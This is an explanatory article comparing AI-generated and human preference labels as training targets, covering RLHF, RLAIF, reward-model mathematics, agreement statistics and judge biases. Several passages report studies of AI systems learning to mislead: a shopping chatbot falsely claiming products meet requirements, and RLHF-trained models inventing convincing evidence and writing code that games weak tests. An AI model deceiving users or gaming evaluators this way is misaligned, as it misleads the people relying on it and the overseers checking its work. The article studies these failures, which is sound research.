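# AI Preferences or Human Preferences as the Target for Training a Model

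## How does a model learn from a teacher's preferences?

Preference training is a stage in building a language model. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Each judgement is a preference label. People supplied the labels for early systems, but since about 2022 developers have also used labels from other language models, which work faster and cost far less. Researchers call a language model a judge when they prompt it to compare or score answers. When developers use a judge's labels or scores to train another model, the judge is the teacher and the other model is the student. Human and AI labels often agree, but when they don't, the developer has to choose which the student should follow.

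In an invented example, an undergraduate asks whether to email a professor before applying for a PhD. One answer is three chatty sentences telling the student to send a short email and mention a paper of the professor's that they liked. The other runs to a page, with headings on timing and etiquette and a formal template at the end. A person prefers the first, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, "prefers" the second, meaning only that it picks that answer when prompted to compare the two. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's choices with those of Reddit users on questions about academic life, and found that people leaned toward concise, informal replies and GPT-5.1 toward longer, more formal ones. Neither answer about the email is wrong, but the person's label would push a student model toward the short,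 informal answer and GPT-5.1's label would push it toward the long, formal one.

### From a pair of answers to a trained student

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating good example answers. Developers give this model a prompt and collect two answers. A person reads both and marks the better one.

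The resulting record contains little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example from PRISM, a public collection of human judgements of model answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. The rejected answer was just "Jacob Zuma", while the chosen one named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The label doesn't record whether the person chose it for the name or for the advice. Some labelling interfaces ask how strongly the person prefers one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that developers still reduce the reply to a binary choice before training. The chosen answer isn't necessarily correct either, because both answers may be bad and the label only marks the better one.

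People cannot read every answer a student will produce during training, so developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is usually a copy of the starting model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the reward r, for any prompt and answer. The bridge between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

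The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting finds the rewards that make the observed labels most probable by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function that turns a gap into a probability. If labellers split 60 to 40 on a pair, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, which reproduces that split.

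Liu and colleagues point out that the basic formula treats all labellers as if they shared one scale of quality. A 60/40 split could come from people who all lean slightly toward A, or from two camps with strong, opposite preferences. The reward model learns the same reward difference of 0.405 in both cases.

Now the student trains. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the judgement of people who are no longer in the loop. Left alone, the student would drift toward answers unlike any that the labellers saw, where the scores deserve little trust. Developers therefore charge it for moving. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, the student maximises

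average reward − β × KL(student ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the student's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat. This penalty keeps the student to answers that the reward model can score accurately, and it preserves some variety in them.

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible student gives answer y with probability

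π(y) = π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. So each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small β makes the factor steep. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero however high its reward. Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues derive from this solution, trains the student on the labels without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning, while aiming at the same optimum.

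### When a model does the labelling

Those formulas don't require the labeller to be human. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure with a teacher model as the labeller.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues used a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the teacher. They gave it instructions, the text at issue and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2, and ended the prompt where the number of the better answer should come. They then read off the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word. This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which carries more information than a single choice. Because models tend to favour one position in the list regardless of content, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Having the teacher write out its reasoning first usually brought its labels closer to human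 ones.

In *Constitutional AI*, the Anthropic paper that introduced RLAIF, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had the teacher judge answers by a constitution, a written list of principles, with sixteen for the labelling stage. For each pair of answers to a provocative prompt, they drew one principle at random and asked the teacher which answer fitted it better. One principle asks for the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Drawing from several principles made the reward model more robust than using one throughout. The steps after labelling were the same as in RLHF.

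Even this founding case mixed AI and human preferences. One reward model learned from 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons, which covered only harmlessness, and 135,296 human comparisons, which covered helpfulness. People also wrote the constitution, in what the paper calls a fairly ad hoc way. For harmlessness, people contributed a page of text and a few worked examples instead of many thousands of separate judgements, and the teacher labelled comparisons according to its reading of that text. The appeal is that anyone can read sixteen principles, unlike tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can read through and summarise. But it is much harder to inspect how the teacher applies a word like "ethical" to a particular pair of responses.

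Some later versions also omit the reward model. Lee and colleagues tested a direct form in which the teacher rates each of the student's answers from 1 to 10 during training. The reward in this form is the rescaled, probability-weighted average of the ratings. More recently, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, another chapter of the same textbook, Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture, and includes more subjective criteria, such as whether the answer conveys intrigue. A model often both writes and applies the rubric.

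### Target or evidence?

A developer can take an AI label in two quite different senses, and the training code looks identical in both.

A teacher's label can be treated as a cheap guess at what a person would have chosen. Lee and colleagues treat it this way. They grade a teacher by the share of its labels that match human labels, and they choose prompts that raise that share. On this view, if GPT-5.1 picks the page with headings and people want the three sentences, the label is a mistake, and the developer should correct or discard it.

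In the other sense, the label is itself the target, and the student should give the answers the teacher picks. The harmlessness labels of Bai and colleagues come close to this. Their training used no human harmlessness labels, so the AI labels had none to match. When a student's replies were too harsh or preachy, one of the researchers' remedies was to rewrite the principles. Human judgement came back in at the end, when crowdworkers compared the finished students.

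The case for treating AI labels as a target rests on the weaknesses of human labels. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimated that, all else equal, GPT-4-Turbo prefers the answer with fewer severe errors 76% of the time, while people prefer it only 63% of the time. If a person missed an error, an AI label that disagrees with theirs may be better to train on.

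A teacher's disagreements with people come from its quirks as well as its better checking, and they are consistent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise averages out as labels accumulate, but bias doesn't, so a million more labels from the same teacher would only make the reward model learn the bias more precisely. It therefore matters a lot whether a given disagreement is a correction or a quirk. In the email example, it is hard to see what GPT-5.1 could know about the reader's needs that would justify the extra page.

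### A mild disagreement, worked through

To see how much damage a small bias can do, suppose that for some prompt the starting model gives answers A and B with equal probability. The teacher prefers A 60% of the time, while people prefer B 60% of the time. This disagreement is mild, since each side prefers its less favored answer 40% of the time.

A reward model that fits the teacher's labels perfectly scores A higher than B by ln 1.5, or 0.405. If the student starts out equally likely to give either answer, the optimal student's odds of answering A are exp(0.405/β). At β = 0.1 that is exp(4.05), or roughly 58 to 1, so the student answers A about 98% of the time. If the developer had used human labels instead, the student would have answered B about 98% of the time.

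| β | Answers A, trained on the teacher's labels | Answers A, trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The student reproduces the split in the labels only at β = 1. At lower values, training exaggerates the preference in the labels. Most people wanted B, which the student gave half the time before training and now gives about one time in fifty.

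Suppose people then compare the trained student's answers with the starting model's, and split evenly when two answers are the same. They choose the trained student's answer about 45% of the time, while the teacher chooses it about 55% of the time. Anyone who measures progress by the teacher's choices will therefore see an improvement, even though the student has got worse by the same margin in human judgement.

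A lower starting probability helps only a little. If the starting model had answered A only 10% of the time, the optimal student at β = 0.1 would still answer A 87% of the time. Removing the penalty makes things worse. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that the optimal student then always gives the top-scored answer, whatever the minority wanted. In an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), a 51 to 49 split becomes 100 to 0. With the penalty at β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the same split would become only about 60 to 40.

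Bai and colleagues had a similar problem. When their teacher reasoned in writing before choosing, it settled firmly on one answer, so its soft labels were close to 0% or 100%. Students trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting the labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and restricting them to between 40% and 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 60% sets a target reward gap of 0.405, the same as in the example, whereas a label of 99% sets a target of 4.6.

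The 98% figure is the result of ideal training on a single prompt with two possible answers. In practice, a student chooses among countless answers, training usually stops short of the optimum, and the reward model is only approximately right. Some of these differences weaken the effect. But a reward model also generalises, so if the teacher's preference follows a feature that many prompts share, such as length, the student can pick up that preference on prompts that nobody labelled.

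### Where the labels come from now

The exact balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert, who estimates that as of 2026 a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI label costs under a cent. Many new teams skip human labels and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Larger developers still use human labels. By Lambert's account, NVIDIA combines human labels bought from the data company Scale AI with AI feedback in its Nemotron models, and the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

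## What does "what humans would prefer" mean?

A shopper asks a store's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and the store has none. The chatbot could falsely claim that two of the sets qualify, admit that none does, or admit it and then talk the shopper into a 4K set by arguing that they would never notice the difference. Which answer humans would prefer depends on which humans are asked and when.

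A paid rater, who labels answers and isn't buying a television, clicks on the answer that seems to fit the developer's instructions better. A rater with the product sheet open would probably choose an honest answer, while one without it might find the false answer more helpful. The shopper can't see the sheet either, and likes the false answer until the television arrives. With more time and information, the shopper would endorse an honest answer, perhaps even the third one if the 4K set turned out well. A representative public might still object to the third answer, because many people don't want a chatbot trying to sway their decisions.

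People can like an answer now but endorse it much less later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this scenario with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Everyone then rated it again, the buyers after learning whether the product met the requirement. The researchers had trained one chatbot on immediate ratings. Its average score fell from 3.74 to 2.65 on the second rating, and its regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item, was 64%. They had trained the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Its average score went from 3.69 to 3.71, and its regret rate was 23%. A developer who compared only the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

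An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the answer itself shapes that expectation. Training can raise the rating by making the outcome better or just by making the user more hopeful. (Flattery, which many users like, can win ratings in much the same way.)

In both training runs, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and supplied the ratings in place of a human. It seems to have imitated people quite well, since real shoppers also liked the misleading chatbot at first. The problem was that it had to imitate this first impression.

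Evidence about what the public wants is more limited. When the PRISM project asked 1,500 people in 75 countries how an AI model should behave, 49% asked for truthfulness and no other value reached a quarter (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 2026). The 49% disagreed about what truthfulness is. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of a question, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought models were holding back. About 18% of all respondents objected to a model that is biased or tries to influence its users, so the third answer might bother the public. Many wishes were also conditional, such as never sounding human unless the user asks, and someone choosing between two answers can't state a condition. The replies averaged 40 words and came from English-speaking crowdworkers, so they are the first thoughts of a broad but unrepresentative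 group.

### Who decides when the teacher disagrees?

If a teacher picks one answer and most raters pick another, the developer's next step depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, and exercising authority. Coyne mainly discusses human raters, but the roles also have fairly clear implications for a teacher that disagrees with them.

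Raters can apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time for. OpenAI used raters this way for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a rough cut-off when choosing raters. The raters' and the teacher's preferences then matter only as predictions of what the designers would decide. When the raters and the teacher disagree about a pair of responses, the designers can look at the pair and decide. If the teacher predicts their decisions better than the raters do, they should use the teacher.

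Raters can instead supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct. The developer should then weigh each label by its reliability. If a teacher model is right on 80% of questions like this one, its label multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A rater who disagrees and is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds against that answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, it takes four such raters to overturn the teacher's answer, because three multiply the odds against it by only 1.5³, or about 3.4, while four multiply them by about 5.1. This assumes that everyone errs independently. Asking the teacher four times wouldn't help in the same way, because a model tends to repeat its errors.

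Some facts are about people's views, such as whether a community finds a word offensive. A representative sample of raters measures those views directly, while the teacher can at best predict them. If 60% of a large sample object to the word and the teacher's label implies that nobody would, the label is wrong, however good the teacher's reasoning. The correct label is 60% rather than a plain yes.

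Raters with authority settle a question because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares a representative group of them to a "mini-legislature". One question Coyne gives as an example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. A teacher's disagreement has no weight here even if its argument is better, though the teacher could still apply principles that such a group had chosen. The group has this authority only if it is random or representative and the developer agrees to defer to it. Crowdworkers hired for convenience don't qualify, so few existing collections of labels would carry this kind of authority.

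In the email example, people and GPT-5.1 disagree about style. Coyne leaves style mostly to the designers, since no fact settles it and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk. That seems only partly right. If the designers want readers to like the answers, what readers like is a fact, and readers' judgments are better evidence of it than GPT-5.1's.

Developers often mix the raters' roles. When the instructions ask only for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, one rater will guess at company policy while another follows their own conscience, and nobody can tell what the labels measure. A company can also pick raters who agree with it and then present their labels as the public's view. This shifts some of the responsibility to the public while the company keeps full control.

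### Do raters have a preference to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often lack the views that polls and votes depend on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave nearly random answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues place preference labels on a spectrum that starts with these non-attitudes, which carry no information about what anyone values. Constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, carry some. Genuine preferences carry the most, and they tend to stay the same when the question is repeated later or reworded. The paper also sets aside measurement artefacts, such as labels from people who misread the task.

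It proposes four checks on a rater:

- the same item on another day;
- the same question in different wording;
- the same pair of answers in the opposite order;
- different items that bear on the same value, to see whether the rater takes a coherent position.

None of them would catch two raters who consistently mean different things by "helpful".

The researchers applied the first check to PRISM and found 44 cases in which someone scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most labels reflect no real preference. To test the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how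 harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points. These headline figures need more care because "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The paper divides the spread of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the spread expected in a random set of that person's scores. A careful rater who separates mild privacy questions from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent.

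The 13-point gap is between the more consistent half of the raters, who judged prompts more harmful, and the less consistent half. If both halves rated equally many prompts, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. An appendix counts 17 flips when the panels draw only on the more consistent half and 11 when they draw only on the less consistent half, but small panels would flip some close verdicts anyway. So the choice of raters changes the labels, but it isn't clear that filtering improves them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

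The "Hello" ratings are probably more relevant to a dispute between raters and a teacher. If a rater would have clicked the other answer a day later, a teacher that picks that answer hasn't gone against any human preference. But consistency isn't enough to show that the teacher is right, because a teacher could pass all four checks while favouring something that nobody wants.

### When training misleads the raters

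Even raters with firm views can be wrong, and training can make them wrong more often. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

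The researchers used three training rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
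|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics, and to stop contradicting itself when defending a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test a rater wrote. Raters made more mistakes on the programs written after training, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540).

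When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the models had learned to mislead because the reward reflected the weaknesses of hurried human checking, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

These models had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the time limits were tight, so the percentages can't be carried over to today's systems. Liang and colleagues later found the same pattern in a shopping experiment, where people discovered the truth only after acting on the advice. As a remedy, they tested simulating the outcome before collecting the rating. Training on shopping conversations alone also affected other tasks. The average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with simulated outcomes and slipped to 0.43 with immediate ratings.

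All this makes quick human approval a poor final test of AI labels.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, so choosing the right kind of human preference won't solve the problem. A rater who marks an answer as more helpful is judging how well it meets a standard, not expressing a wish. On this view, the developer should aim at the standard and treat the label only as information about it.

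Aiming at what people would want if they knew more works in the television example, because only the shopper's knowledge changes. But preferences also change for reasons that have little to do with knowledge, as when someone takes up a new way of life, adapts to a bad situation or becomes addicted to something. Neither the earlier nor the later preference is then better informed, so the developer needs some other reason to serve one of them. Serving whatever the person wants at the moment is also risky, since it can reward a system for changing people into users who are easier to please. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that labels record preferences only as they were on the day of collection, and that a deployed model keeps following them while people and the world change.

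A majority vote doesn't settle what humans would prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy, but the same people might oppose such a model once they considered the law and the effect on writers. And if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, majority labels will train the model to be insensitive to it too.

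Researchers rarely say which of these they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather each system follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A good general assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others on request.

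An AI teacher with a constitution compares answers with a written standard, which is closer to the proposal than having people pick the answers they like, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count constitutional AI among the methods already moving in their direction. But somebody still has to decide how to apply a standard such as respecting the user's autonomy, for example whether talking the shopper into a 4K set violates it. If the teacher alone decides, its labels determine what the standard means in practice, and the developer can't find out whether people read it the same way without asking some of them.

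Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept this. They suggest training assistants on human judgements of good assistance, and they grant that even a formal theory of moral reasoning would ultimately have to be checked against human judgement. But the people doing the checking need better conditions than a three-minute limit. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, the correct answers used to identify the raters' mistakes also came from people, three to five per question, who had no time limit.

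## How often do AI and human labels agree?

A common way to check an AI labeler is to measure its raw agreement with people, which is the share of answer pairs on which both prefer the same answer. Recent models often score between 65% and 85%, but choosing at random would already give about 50%.

Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If each labeller uses two labels equally often, p_e is 0.5, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.35/0.5, or 0.70.

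Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who both use one label 95% of the time. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an actual agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. But kappa can also mislead in such cases. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations involving reading files, but −0.01 on violations involving the agent's computing environment. The second figure was so low largely because these violations were rare, so a few disagreements brought kappa down to about zero despite high raw agreement.

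### How much do ties matter?

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared about 541,000 judgements from 21 AI judges with the labels of three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people had compared chatbots' answers to open-ended questions, raw agreement was 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell better answers from worse ones, and recommend reporting kappa as the main figure.

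Chance agreement explains less than half of the gap between 85% agreement and the kappa of 0.48 that the paper equates with it. On a balanced choice between two answers, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. According to the paper, MT-Bench has three balanced labels (A, B and tie), which would lower chance agreement to a third and raise the kappa to 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be 71% for the kappa to be 0.48.

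The rest of the gap seems to come from pairs that people called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out but kappa apparently counts. Suppose people call a quarter of the pairs a tie, while a judge never calls a tie and agrees with people on 85% of the other pairs. Agreement over all pairs is then 0.85 × 0.75, or 64%. Chance agreement is 37.5%, so kappa is 0.42, well inside the reported range. RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, has no ties, and chance agreement explains nearly all of the gap there. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0% of RewardBench's labels, which should give a kappa of 0.88, and the paper reports 0.879.

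Some AI judges rarely call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 judged about 5,100 pairs of answers from chatbots that search the web. Users had called about 32% of the pairs ties, including pairs where they found both answers bad, while GPT-4.1 called 4.25% ties. When users picked a winner, GPT-4.1 picked the same one 66% of the time. Over all the pairs, the paper's counts imply about 48% agreement.

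Newer models also disagree with people over ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared research ideas and gave the same label as human annotators on 64% and 65% of comparisons, respectively. They picked the opposite idea on 10% and 7%. In the rest, either the model or the annotators called a tie while the other picked an idea.

An agreement figure that leaves out ties won't reveal a bias in how the teacher model breaks them. Training labels are usually binary, so the teacher usually has to pick one answer even when people find two equally good. Its pick then creates a preference that people don't have. This does little harm if the teacher picks at random, but if it always picks the more formal answer, the student model learns to be formal.

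### How often do two people agree?

A teacher can't be expected to match people much better than people match each other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues created the MT-Bench labels by having 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers of six models. Their paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reports agreement with and without ties and the agreement rate for random choices, which is enough to estimate kappa.

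| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% (kappa about 0.70) | 81–82% (about 0.63) |
| Ties counted | 66% (about 0.49) | 63–67% (about 0.45–0.50) |

Norman and colleagues' range of 0.38 to 0.51 is therefore close to the agreement between two people on this benchmark. Haldar and Hockenmaier got a similar result from the 761 MT-Bench pairs that had at least two human labels. Agreement between people was 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The three judges in their study, all smaller open models, scored between 0.24 and 0.43.

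Agreement between humans varies a lot from task to task, though. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), two experts agreed on 79% of one set of comparisons and 90% of another. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people labeled pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences, and matched the existing labels only 56% of the time. Agreement of 70% would therefore be poor on the experts' comparisons but excellent on HH-RLHF. Wu also secretly swapped some of the raters' choices before asking them to explain those choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

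Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. In the MT-Bench experiment, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when the two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was far better. In preference training, both answers often come from the model being trained, so they are probably closer in quality than a typical benchmark pair. Benchmark results may therefore overstate how often AI and human labels agree in training.

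Another trap is comparing a judge's match with a majority vote to the agreement between two individuals. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed 56% of the time on which argument was more persuasive, while a model matched the majority 72% of the time. But a majority vote removes some of the noise in individual judgements, so the comparison favours the model, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns about its own results. If every pair divided people equally, an agreement of 56% would mean that each person sides with the more popular answer about 67% of the time. The model's real lead is then closer to 5 points than to 16. (It still had the advantage when the researchers compared it with one left-out person at a time.)

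Some disagreements are human mistakes. When people's choices on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. This suggests GPT-4 was sometimes right, although a persuasive explanation can also talk people out of a correct answer.

JudgeBench, the third benchmark in the 21-judge study, avoids much of this uncertainty because its labels record which answer is correct in areas such as maths and coding. Kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, more than four times the range on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a developer who chose it as a teacher for its agreement with human preferences would have got a poor judge of correctness. Norman and colleagues limited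 or switched off step-by-step reasoning for most of the models that use it, so those models might do better in normal use.

### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a teacher copies a random person's choice but flips it by accident 20% of the time. It then picks A with probability

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

Answer A is still ahead. The reward gap that the Bradley-Terry formula fits to these labels shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but A keeps the higher reward at any flip rate below 50%. With the KL penalty at β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal student would give answer A more than 99% of the time.

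Suppose a teacher's only fault is a bias toward long answers, and people prefer the longer answer in half of all pairs. The teacher agrees with people on all of those pairs, but when they prefer the shorter answer, it picks the longer one 40% of the time. It therefore disagrees with people on 20% of all pairs, and its kappa is 0.60, the same as for a teacher that flipped 20% of people's choices at random. But the biased teacher picks the longer answer 70% of the time, while people do so 50% of the time. A reward model that saw only length would learn from this teacher's labels to score the longer answer 0.85 higher, whereas it would learn no gap from human labels. The student can earn that extra reward on every prompt by writing more.

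Experiments mostly support this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels replaced by arbitrary ones scored 0.804 on RewardBench, close to the result with clean labels. With half replaced, it still scored 0.757. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested student models that learned from an automatic answer checker instead of from preferences. Moderate random errors by the checker slowed training but barely changed final performance. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "Certainly", the student plateaued at a mediocre level, and when the word was "python", its reward collapsed to nearly zero.

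Random errors do damage too. Wu flipped HH-RLHF labels at random and trained two small reward models on the result. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the damage would hardly show up in an ordinary check. But the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers fell by half when Wu flipped 16% of the labels for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one. The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences reversed 23% of the smaller model's preferences, while flipping the 30% that were closest calls reversed 40%. This is a problem for AI labels because AI judges and people disagree most on close calls.

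Human labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who share working conditions may all shift their judgements the same way, and that a reward model would probably learn the shift. Human and AI errors can each include both noise and bias.

### Does position bias reach the student?

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues measured position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. They showed AI judges two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 favoured whichever came first in 30% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in 75%.

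Some newer judges have nearly lost this bias. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdict on fewer than 4% of MT-Bench pairs when the order was reversed, but Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, did so on 19%. Qwen also gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test in the same order, so a developer who checked only whether its verdicts stayed the same on a repeat test would have thought it very reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a recent model from a leading company, still showed the bias when Wedgwood and colleagues put answers in random order. It picked the second answer 61% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

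Position bias is a systematic error in the judge, but the student can't learn to exploit it if the order is random, because it can't write an answer that is more likely to come second. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, makes the general point that systematic errors behave much like noise when the student can't exploit them. Judging each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes most of this noise. The bias would become harmful if a developer always put, say, the more formal answer second, because the judge would then tend to reward formality. A preference for length or formality is harder to remove, because these are properties of the answer itself, whatever its position.

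### What do judges and people disagree about?

Wedgwood and colleagues compared the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with people's choices on 27,734 pairs from three human preference datasets, after removing prompts with an objectively correct answer. The models agreed with people on 68% to 70.5% of pairs and with each other on about 82%.

If the judges' disagreements with people were independent, two judges that each matched people 70% of the time would match each other only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58% of the time. The judges match each other more often than that, so they have something in common that the human labels lack. They may share a bias, or they may all track a sensible average view while individual people are noisy. We can't tell which from the agreement figures alone.

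The researchers therefore looked for features of the answers that lead judges and people to prefer different answers, without starting from a list of suspected biases. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with only a few features, then learned 32 features that recur in these differences. GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature from the five pairs where it was strongest, and a smaller model tested the description on 100 other pairs. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred by people and by each judge, holding the difference in length fixed.

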